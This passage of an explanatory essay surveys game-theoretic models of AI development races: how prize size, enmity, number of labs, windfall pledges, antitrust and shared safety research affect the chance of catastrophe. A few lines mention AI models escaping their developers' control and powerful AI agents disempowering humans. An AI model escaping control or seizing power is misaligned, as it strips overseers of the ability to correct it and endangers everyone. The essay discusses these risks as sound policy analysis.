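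The order in which Gan removes the two forces matters because their effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including its better chance of winning. Its threshold for accepting delay is therefore 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), or 8.25%. The threshold would be 0.75% without the contest and 2.75% without the externality. The forces' joint effect is attributed to whichever one Gan removes first, and averaging the two orders splits it between them.

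If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. The contest's average share falls to 44%, so the hazard externality accounts for more of the danger than the contest does.

### How much of Gan's result comes from its assumptions?

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of labs come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed a discount rate, the prize's share of the industry's value and a racing lab's research share of 50%, then set the decisiveness of the contest so that 50% would be the labs' best choice.

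The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race as fast as Gan assumed, but it doesn't predict how fast they will race. At that speed, the value of a month is 8.3%, and impatience and the hazard externality together can account for only 0.75%. The rest must come from the contest because the model has no other source of value.

The calibration also cannot separate how valuable the prize is from how decisive the contest is, because it fixes only the product of the two. In the baseline, the prize is half of the industry's value, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A prize of a quarter of the industry's value would fit equally well if a one-year lead multiplied the odds by six.

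With everything else fixed, halving either the prize's share or the contest's decisiveness reduces the research share from 50% to about 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. Doubling the decisiveness raises the research share to 95%, the model's maximum, and the risk to 81%. But multiplying B and Π by the same factor changes nothing, for the same reason that doubling the market made no difference to the two firms with products to test.

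Gan could not fit the model when the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no level of decisiveness then makes 50% the best choice. The same total danger falls in fewer months, so a lab avoids more of it by getting through them quickly. The labs still race in these cases. With decisiveness at its baseline value and a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research.

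The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, but for a different reason. Delay is then worth so little that impatience and the hazard externality would push labs past 50% even if the prize were a lottery. Surveys Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate of the risk at 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the model should use a higher figure than the surveys', because it assumes that takeoff happens and that labs go through it at full speed. Someone who still puts the risk below 12% doesn't need the prize to explain why labs hurry.

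More safety research helps less than it might, because labs respond by going faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs would put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. They lose nothing by doing this because their payoff doesn't include what customers pay them during the race.

### Profits before the finish

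*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes these interim profits. Two developers race over a series of rounds towards AI supremacy in some field. In each round they share a market worth 4, and the first to finish gets a prize of 10,000. Working safely costs 1 per round. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned without hurting its rival.

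The developers tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating their best strategy, so a strategy spreads if it earns more than the alternatives.

In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, and interim profits hardly matter. Two safe developers each expect half the prize, or 50 per round. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round. Each would expect 75 without the risk of a setback, and a private risk of 60% lowers that to 30. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize unless it has a setback, so it expects 60 and its rival gets almost nothing.

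Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both were safe. With s for the unsafe developer's speed, the results for a short race are:

- If the private risk is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe play wins and is also better for the developers as a group, because they get the prize sooner. At a speed of 1.5, this means a risk below 33%.
- If it is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or 33% and 78% here, unsafe play wins although both developers would be better off if both were safe.
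- If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe play wins and is better for both.

The factor of 3 comes from comparing the strategies in a population that is half safe and half unsafe. A safe developer wins half a prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer that avoids a setback wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, and the unsafe developer also finishes sooner. A developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival does no better in a short race, because one safe round is enough to put it behind.

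These thresholds stay the same if a setback also destroys what the rival has earned, because a safe developer that is losing a short race has earned almost nothing.

The problem can reverse in a long race. Over a million rounds, the final prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the developers care mostly about interim profits. Suppose the private risk is 20% and inspectors catch an unsafe developer in half of the rounds. In those rounds, the unsafe developer earns nothing and a safe rival takes the whole market.

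| Expected payoff per round | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short race, 60% private risk | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Long race, 20% private risk, half of unsafe rounds detected | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.8 |

In the long race, a developer earns more by playing safe whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were unsafe than if both were safe. Han and colleagues concluded that it may sometimes be better to encourage risk-taking in long races. But they counted only the developers' payoffs, so "better" here means better for the two developers together. If accidents also hurt customers or bystanders, safe play could still be better for society.

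Whether a race is short in this sense depends more on how the final prize compares with what firms earn along the way than on how long the race lasts. The labs in Gan's model are like developers in a short race because they have no interim profits to protect.

### Sharing the prize

If the gap between winning and losing makes firms skimp on safety, they could agree in advance to narrow it. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers would promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. They focused mainly on the version in which every team knows every team's capability.

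Let t be the share of the winnings that firms pledge. Let d be how bad it is for a firm when money goes to the good causes instead of to itself, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge reduces the value of winning safely from 1 to 1 − td. It also narrows the gap between winning and losing from e to (1 − t)e, because the donated money does the same good whoever wins. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

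e(1 − t)/(1 − td).

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 1 and d is 0.4.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 87% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

If the leader pledges to give away 87% of its winnings, its expected payoff still more than triples. The runner-up has so little to gain from overtaking that the leader can be completely safe, and the leader's technology is certain to work instead of having a one in five chance.

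A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe anyway would refuse to sign, since the pledge would cost it money and bring it nothing. So would a leader that cared too little about the good causes. The less safe the race, the less a leader needs to care about them to sign. If its safety would be 0.2 without a clause, it will sign some clause that guarantees full safety as long as d is no more than 0.83. If its safety would be 0.8, the limit is 0.56.

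Bova and colleagues assumed that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm can gain by letting the others give money away. They also found that firms that signed before knowing their positions in the race would usually not want to withdraw after learning them, although the leader would often prefer a weaker clause.

But that comparison covers only the period before the race ends. During the race, the leader benefits from the pledge because it discourages its rival from cutting corners. Once a firm has won without a disaster, it gains nothing by paying. Firms therefore have to commit before they know who will win, and the commitment has to be enforceable against a winner that wants to escape it. If they expect the winner to get out of paying, the pledge will not make them any more careful.

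The AI researcher Jan Leike made this objection in 2020, in a critique later posted online as *jan leike on the windfall clause*. He argued that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid a single year's payment. The clause's drafters would have to work before there was any windfall, perhaps with a millionth of that budget. One reader replied that extra spending on lawyers brings diminishing returns, so the imbalance may matter less than it seems. However, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of how the clause would fare in English courts, argues that the usual remedies for breach of contract could be so weak that the clause would be practically unenforceable. Better drafting may not solve that problem.

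AI companies' current pledges are much smaller. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved, and OpenAI was also outlining plans, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). The companies present these plans as a way to spread the benefits of AI and help people whose work it disrupts, not as a way to slow a race. In the example above, even a 5% pledge that bound both firms would raise the leader's safety only from 0.20 to 0.21, and Anthropic's commitment does not bind its rivals.

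## Do more competitors mean less safety?

In the race between teams that know nothing about their capabilities, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Several later models also predict that more competitors mean more danger, but others predict that the danger can be greatest with two. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about what a new competitor brings to the race and who can cause a disaster.

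### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modeled a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to a catastrophe that harms everyone.

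Their model also has a critical market size. Firms can expect to gain when AGI arrives if the market is smaller than this and to lose if it is larger, yet they still race in larger markets. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

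A small example with invented numbers behaves the same way. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the other firms 0, while a disaster gives every firm −1. If a firm reaches AGI first, its chance of causing a disaster equals the share of its resources it puts into speed. If every firm put all its resources into speed, the industry would reach AGI at a rate of 0.6 a year. Firms discount the future at 5% a year.

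| Firms sharing the pool | Chance of disaster | What each firm can expect when AGI arrives | Chance of disaster with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 0.73 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 0.17 | 20.3% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.6% | −0.08 | 27.2% |
| 6 | 28.1% | −0.16 | 29.2% |

The critical size here is three firms. With four firms, each one's expected payoff at the start of the race is −0.06. If one dropped out while the other three carried on as before, its payoff would fall to −0.19, because it would still face the danger but could no longer win. So all four stay in, although each would get 0 if nobody raced.

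In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe below the critical size and raises it above. The last column of the table shows the same reversal. With two firms, the end of the race is good for both on average, and extra resources bring it closer. A firm that misses one chance to win will soon have another, so it can be careful. With four firms, the end of the race is bad on average. Extra resources bring that end closer too, which makes an unfinished race worth less to a firm, so it has less to lose by gambling on a quick win.

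Limiting developers' computing power has been proposed as a way to make AI safer, but in an industry with few firms, a limit could take away resources that the firms would have spent largely on safety. Dziuda suggested combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. In a crowded industry, the same support would make the race more dangerous.

### Labs that bring their own computers

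A new competitor may bring new money and chips instead of taking a share of what the industry already has. Gan assumes that it does, so total computing power in the model grows with the number of labs.

| Labs | Reduction in danger needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
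| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan proved that each additional lab raises every lab's threshold for accepting delay. This is partly because each lab has one more rival from which it could take the prize. Each lab also takes into account a smaller part of the danger it creates, because Gan assumed that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same regardless of the number of labs. With four labs instead of two, each contributes a quarter of that danger instead of half.

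That assumption isolates the labs' incentives, but it's an odd description of the physical risk. A fourth lab training its own models would presumably add some danger, so Gan also considered the case in which every lab adds a fixed amount of risk. The threshold is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. It falls after three because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs stand to earn, so each lab does less capability research when there are four or five than when there are three.

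Total risk still rises with the number of labs, because five labs race no harder than two but a catastrophe can start in more places. Gan's figures imply a risk of more than 80% with five labs, compared with 60% or less with two. This is a numerical result for one to five labs, and Gan did not show that it holds for other parameters.

### When two is the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the American and German nuclear programmes of 1942. Physicists on both sides worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone, whichever side built the bomb.

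In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology more powerful and the player more likely to win, but loosening it beyond some unknown threshold destroys everyone. If any player crosses the threshold, all of them get −1. Otherwise, the winner gets π and the others get 0.

The player with the loosest restraint sets the risk for all. Anyone more careful than that gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all the players choose the same level. How safe that level can be depends only on the most reckless player, the one that values the prize most. With n players, it has no reason to loosen its restraint slightly if

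α × (n − 1)/n² × π/(1 + π/n) ≤ ε.

α is the decisiveness of a ratio-form contest, π is the prize for the most reckless player, and ε is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when restraint loosens by 1%. The left side compares what the player gains by loosening its restraint with what it would lose in a catastrophe. The table evaluates it for α = 1 and π = 0.5. The last column uses Polborn's example, which assumes that each step towards looser restraint adds the same amount of risk.

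| Players | Rise in the chance of winning from 1% less restraint | Loss in a catastrophe | Left side | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 points | 1.25 | 0.100 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.22 points | 1.17 | 0.095 | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.16 points | 1.10 | 0.073 | 6.8% |

With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. A catastrophe remains about as bad for each player, because the player loses its own life however many others die. In this model, a lone developer takes no risk because it has nobody to beat, so the increase in danger comes from adding a second developer.

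The result depends on the prize being small compared with the catastrophe. If π is above 1, a third player can increase the risk. With π = 10, the chance of catastrophe rises from 29% with two players to 35% with five. A prize of 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5 on the scale used earlier. Many people would value winning less than that if the catastrophe were human extinction, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost may value winning far more.

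Polborn also kept the most reckless player's preferences fixed while adding others, but a newcomer could be more reckless than anyone already in the race. If two players each value the prize at 0.2, the risk is 4.3%. Adding a third who values it at 0.5 would double the risk to 8.7%.

Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, whatever the number of players, because a player gains nothing by showing restraint when everyone else has abandoned it entirely. Polborn concentrated on the safest equilibrium, arguing that players would naturally settle on it. When decisiveness is high enough, however, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium.

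### Whose carelessness counts?

If we change Polborn's model so that only the winner's technology can cause the catastrophe, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed, the same numbers give a risk that rises with the number of players, from 14% with two to 21% with five. A small advantage still matters less as the field grows, but a player's carelessness now endangers that player only if it wins, and its chance of winning falls even faster than the effect of a small advantage.

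Any competitor can cause a catastrophe in both Gan's and Polborn's models, but only in Gan's do the labs' risks add up. Polborn's players all face the same unknown threshold, so a level of restraint that is safe for one is safe for everyone. If five players each take a 5% risk, the total risk is 5% when they share a threshold and 23% when their risks are independent.

Each description could fit some of the dangers of AI. If a widely used training method produces uncontrollable models above a certain level of capability, five labs using it all run the same risk. A stolen model or a botched release is more like a separate accident that can happen at one lab and not another. For accidents of this kind, more labs mean more chances for something to go wrong, even if each lab is as careful as before.

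### A larger field may have a stronger winner

Armstrong and colleagues found a different reason why more teams can help. It applies when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has less need to take risks. With n teams and an enmity of e, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of

x/(1 + e(n − 1)),

or complete safety if this is more than 1.

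More rivals make a team of any given capability less careful, unless it is capable enough to be completely safe. With an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.67 against one rival but only 0.33 against four. But the most capable team always wins, and the best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the better of two. The table shows the combined effect when capability ranges from 0 to μ.

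| Teams | Chance of disaster, μ = 1 | Chance of disaster, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 63% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 68% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 78% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 83% | 34% |

When μ is 1, no team is capable enough to choose complete safety, and the extra recklessness has the larger effect. When μ is 4, two teams are in danger only if both have a capability below 1.5, which happens 14% of the time. The winner then has, on average, a one in three chance of causing a disaster. Five teams are in danger only if all of them are below 3, which happens 24% of the time. But the best of five such teams is usually not far below 3, so its average risk is only one in six. Multiplying gives an overall chance of disaster of 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

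Once there are more than four teams, adding another raises the risk again, and with ten teams the risk is seven times as high as with two. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if the risk with two is already about 5% or less.

If teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, more rivals always increase the danger. The top two teams in a large field tend to be closer together, so the leader has less room to be careful. With μ and e both equal to 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from one third to one sixth and raises the risk from 67% to 83%. A larger field can reduce the danger when teams keep their capabilities private, but frontier labs publish test results for their models, so they probably know too much about each other to benefit.

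### Would mergers make the race safer?

Armstrong and colleagues thought that the most helpful way to change the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. They saw little use in splitting teams up. Even where splitting might help, someone would have to make sure that the new teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

By Gan's figures, consolidation also reduces the risk, from 75% with three labs to 53% with two. The reduction would be the same whether the third lab's computing power disappeared or passed to the other two, because they would aim for the same speed either way. With more chips, they could reach that speed using a smaller share of them.

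In Polborn's model, a merger that reduces three players to two raises the risk slightly, from 8.7% to 9.1%, if the most reckless player's preferences stay the same. A merger that made that player more cautious could lower the risk. UChicago Harris reported that, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government-backed project that put safety before speed could make the race less dangerous despite adding a competitor, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

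None of these models includes everything society might lose through consolidation. Gan's model, for example, cannot be used to estimate what buyers would pay if two labs controlled the market. Choi and colleagues point out that if hospitals and banks depend on a few AI systems, a fault in one could disrupt many organisations at once. They also found that competition authorities in several countries had studied the market for AI models without systematically examining how competition affects safety.

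A more basic worry is that the winner could become too powerful. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper about powerful AI agents, argues that humans are less likely to be disempowered if there are several such agents than if one dominates. Race models usually end when someone wins, so they can't be used to weigh this danger against the risks of the race itself. A policy that leaves a single, careful developer may look ideal in Polborn's model but still be a bad idea if nobody can restrain that developer afterwards.

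### Agreements without a merger

Firms could also coordinate on safety while continuing to compete for customers. According to Gan, US guidance applies the "rule of reason" to qualifying research joint ventures and standards work, which means weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of banning them outright. Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but acknowledges that the model doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

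An agreement to slow down can still hurt customers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in September 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The joint benchmark leaves out this loss. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own, but a company in a race may be unwilling to do that.

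US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Giving his personal opinion, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that people should be deeply suspicious of AI companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Fewer firms, or firms that act together, may be safer in a model because they no longer need to hurry, but they could also use safety rules to keep new rivals out.

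Labs may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their cooperation on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives frontier labs more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance on what the law allows. One said that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

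Another expert, citing a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers, doubted that antitrust agencies are allowed to excuse an agreement's harm to competition by pointing to other kinds of benefits. If this expert is right, joint safety testing would be easier to defend than a slowdown. Labs can share tests and still compete on speed, whereas the main argument for a slowdown is that less competition on speed would prevent a catastrophe.

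## What changes when discoveries, safety methods and risks spread between rivals?

A spillover is knowledge, a safety method or harm that passes from one competitor to others, as when one lab gives another a safety test. The models so far have mostly assumed that what a firm learns stays inside the firm. If discoveries spread, a firm gains less of a lead by going faster. If safety methods spread, firms can make their technology safer, but they may respond by taking more risk. If rivals' products share hidden faults, a firm can learn from a competitor's disaster instead of having its own.

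### Published discoveries

Gan considered an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. The labs then work from the same frontier and all finish on the same day. Gan proved that they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even though each lab would still choose how much research to do.

If rival labs publish everything, none can get ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed. The hazard externality also disappears. When three labs keep their findings private, one can arrive a month sooner while adding only a third of the danger that would result from all three arriving a month sooner. When they publish everything, each lab's research moves the date for all of them, so a lab that brings its own arrival forward by a month adds the danger of the whole industry arriving a month sooner.

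Each lab therefore weighs delay as it would under the common rule, which leads to the same 69-month takeoff and 6% chance of catastrophe. Firms usually have too little incentive to pay for research that rivals can copy, and here that weak incentive makes the race safer.

Gan presents this result as a benchmark and names three ways real releases fall short of it. Labs publish with a lag, and with Gan's numbers a three-month head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 39%. Labs also keep some research secret, which gives them a private reason to speed up again. And published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Publishing only to domestic labs would require some way to keep others from reading the findings. The only danger in the model is a loss of control over AI, so it also leaves out what criminals might do with the published methods.

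Stafford and colleagues were less hopeful about a world in which rivals can't keep secrets. Openness could lead a capable laggard to take fewer risks by letting it catch up, but it could also bring in a laggard that was previously too weak to compete. A competitor with a temporary lead might take more risk to use it before it disappears. Equal knowledge ends the race in Gan's model, because labs that share every finding also arrive at the same time, but not in Stafford and colleagues' model, because either player can still deploy first.

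### Safety methods that rivals can copy

A safety method is a public good if every firm can use it once one firm has paid for it. Suppose a method costs $30 million to develop and would save each of five labs $10 million in expected losses. Together the labs would save $50 million, but none would pay for the method alone, and each would rather wait for another to develop it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two reasons to expect too little safety research. The results are mostly ideas and algorithms, which spread more easily than other assets, and most of the cost comes at the start. The paper suggests that if the law made AI firms insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, they would in effect have to join a shared research venture on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also proposes that labs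 work together on safety research, to avoid a race to the bottom.

A firm may withhold even a free safety method because it does not want its rival to succeed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to a firm, where e is the firm's enmity towards the rival. Suppose such a method would raise the winner's chance of safe success from 60% to 80%. The method is worth 0.1 to the loser if enmity is 0.5, but nothing if enmity is 1, in which case the loser has no reason to share it.

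Harm can spread as well as knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions carry more weight in overall safety. Let w be that weight, from 0 if only the winner's precautions count to 0.5 if both teams' count equally. For two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, and with the higher score certain to win, their result reduces to

s = μ(1 − we)/(2e),

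again with a ceiling of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1.

| Enmity | Only the winner's precautions count | Loser's have a weight of 0.25 | Both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 41% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |

Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would be completely safe if only the winner's precautions counted, but they face a 25% chance of disaster if both teams' precautions count. Each team takes less care when part of the benefit goes to its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a parallel in air pollution, where countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides since 1985. They attribute the difference to the larger share of the benefit that a country keeps when it cuts sulphur.

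When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams become more careful if enmity is below 1, because their precautions matter to them even if they lose. Fairly strong teams are then the most reckless, and they are also more likely to win.

All this assumes that overall safety is an average across teams, so one team's care can make up for another's carelessness. If the most reckless competitor sets the risk for everyone, as in Polborn's model, extra care by the others does not reduce that risk.

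### When a safer technology leads to a riskier race

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues found that this effect can be strong enough to make a race more dangerous overall. Making the strongest version of a technology safer reduces the danger of each use, but it can also tempt players to use it when they would otherwise have waited or deployed a weaker version they understood better.

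In their numerical example, a player that deploys one level below its limit has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The table shows the chance, calculated from their figures, that a race with a leader and a laggard ends in disaster, for different levels of risk from the strongest version.

| Risk each time a player deploys its strongest version | Chance the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.6 |
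|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4% | 8% |
| 30% | 4% | 32% |
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

With an enmity of 0.3 and a risk of 22%, neither player deploys anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version. When the risk falls to 19%, the leader deploys the weaker version at once, and both would use the strongest version if they drew level. At 16%, both always deploy the strongest version they can. The safety improvement has therefore raised the chance that the race ends in disaster from 4% to 17%. Even if the risk from the strongest version fell to 5%, that chance would still be slightly above 4%.

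Once both players always deploy their strongest version, they cannot become less cautious, so any further safety improvement makes the race safer. They reach this point when the risk falls below about 17% with an enmity of 0.3, and below about 30% with an enmity of 0.6. Safety research is therefore more likely to reduce the danger between bitter rivals, because they deploy their strongest version even when the risk is higher.

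Stafford and colleagues concluded that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a larger one. Their example was fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had not fielded for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement could persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to field while substantial risks remained. In other cases, researchers could work on making a weaker version of the technology safer.

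Labs in Gan's model also respond to better safety research by speeding up, but this cancels only part of the safety gain. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. This differs from Stafford and colleagues' result partly because Gan's labs can adjust their speed by small amounts, while players who must either deploy or wait can change their behaviour abruptly.

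However, the labs in Gan's model don't become more careful when safety research is less productive. If it were 25% less productive, they would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would rise to 89%. Waiting would bring too little new safety knowledge to be worth the delay.

Risk compensation also requires somebody to be holding back. One reader of the online essay *notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI developers are, and argued that if they are already going as fast as they can, safety work is simply good. The lower rows of the table support this argument for players who already deploy the strongest technology they have. To know whether a safety advance could backfire, we would need to know what developers are withholding because they consider it too dangerous.

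### Learning from a rival's launch

Firms may also disagree about who should find out whether a technology is dangerous. In a model by Choi and colleagues, two firms have each built an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can deploy its product now or spend a period testing it. A firm that deploys learns for certain whether its product is safe and can withdraw it if it causes a catastrophe. A safe product always passes the test, but an unsafe one may pass too.

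A firm that waits can also learn about its own product's risk by watching its rival. The two products' risks are correlated, so the firm's own product is likely to be more dangerous than it thought if the rival's causes a catastrophe, and safer if the rival's succeeds. But a rival that succeeds keeps more than half of the market because it moved first.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this first-mover advantage. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, and a better model can help its engineers build the next one. Customers may also be reluctant to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. These advantages vary between markets. For instance, a company gains less from its users' data if rivals can get similar data or if more data soon stops improving the product.

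Suppose the market is worth $1 billion in each of two periods, and a catastrophe would cost a firm serving all of it $1 billion. Firms that deploy together split both the market and the liability equally. A firm that deploys alone keeps 80% of the market if its rival enters later. Either both products are safe or neither is.

If there is a 55% chance that the products are unsafe and both firms deploy now, each has a 45% chance of earning $500 million twice and a 55% chance of losing $500 million, for an expected payoff of $175 million. A firm that deploys alone has a 45% chance of earning $1 billion and then $800 million, and a 55% chance of losing $1 billion, for an expected payoff of $260 million. Its rival waits and earns the remaining $200 million if the product proves safe, for an expected payoff of $90 million. If both firms wait and their tests catch 95% of unsafe products, each has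 an expected payoff of $198 million.

The table gives a firm's expected payoff in millions of dollars in this case and three others.

| Chance of being unsafe | Test catches | Both deploy now | Deploys alone | Waits while rival deploys | Both wait | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 95% | 175 | 260 | 90 | 198 | Both deploy |
| 60% | 95% | 100 | 120 | 80 | 171 | Both deploy or both wait |
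| 65% | 70% | 25 | −20 | 70 | 9 | Both wait |
| 75% | 95% | −125 | −300 | 50 | 88 | Both wait |

When the chance of being unsafe is 55%, each firm does better by deploying, whether the other deploys or waits, even though both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

At 60%, a firm wants to wait if its rival waits, but to deploy if its rival deploys. Both firms waiting and both deploying are therefore equilibria, and the firms may end up in the worse one because each fears missing out. A believable assurance that the rival would wait could be enough to prevent this, whereas at 55% each firm would be tempted to break a promise to wait.

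The fear of missing out depends partly on how the firms share the damage. If both deploy, each pays for only half of the catastrophe, so deploying alongside a rival costs less than deploying alone. If each had to pay the full $1 billion, both firms in the 60% case would wait.

When the risk is 65% and a test catches only 70% of unsafe products, the problem reverses. Both firms would learn what they need to know from one launch, and together they would expect $50 million, compared with about $18 million if both waited. But the firm that launched would lose $20 million on average, while its rival would gain $70 million from watching, so each waits for the other and neither launches. At 75%, the risk is so high that waiting is best for the firms both individually and jointly.

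These examples follow the order of the paper's general results. With an 80% share for the first mover and the same costs, firms deploy at once if the chance of being unsafe is below 50%, which also maximises their joint profit. Between 50% and about 62%, they may race to the bottom. Between 62% and 73%, they may launch too little, and above 73% competition makes no difference. Whether these distortions occur depends on how good the tests are and how closely the risks are correlated. The ranges assume that firms with two possible equilibria settle on the one that is better for both. If they don't, the fear of missing out can produce a race in other cases too.

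Choi and colleagues assume that test results stay private. If the firms in the 65% case pooled them, an unsafe product would have to pass both tests, which would happen 9% of the time instead of 30%. Each firm could then expect $146 million from waiting, without needing the other to launch. Pooling would not stop the race in the 55% case, because it would raise the payoff from waiting from $198 million to only $224 million, less than the $260 million from deploying alone.

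### How similar are the risks?

Correlated risks make a race to the bottom more likely because a first-mover advantage matters only if the rival also has a safe product to sell. Suppose tests are perfect and each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A firm that deploys alone now instead of waiting loses $100 million on average in the first period. If the risks are perfectly correlated, both products are safe 45% of the time, and the first mover's extra 30% of the market is worth $135 million on average, more than the loss. If the risks are independent, both are safe only 20% of the time and the advantage is worth $61 million, so a firm would deploy early only if it expected its rival to do the same.

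Some evidence suggests that AI models from different companies fail in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that the companies use overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning methods and model designs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites other evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

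*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of similarity researchers find between models can change drastically with the definition of independence they compare against and the models and questions they choose. Wrong answers and poor forecasts are also only indirect evidence about catastrophes. For example, two models could make the same mistakes about elections and still differ in whether they escape their developers' control.

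### When is too little deployment a problem?

In this model, launching too little means launching less than the firms would jointly choose. If a catastrophe would do enough damage to outsiders, and the second period doesn't matter far more than the first, society does best when neither firm deploys early. In that case, firms that wait for each other out of self-interest are also doing what is best for society.

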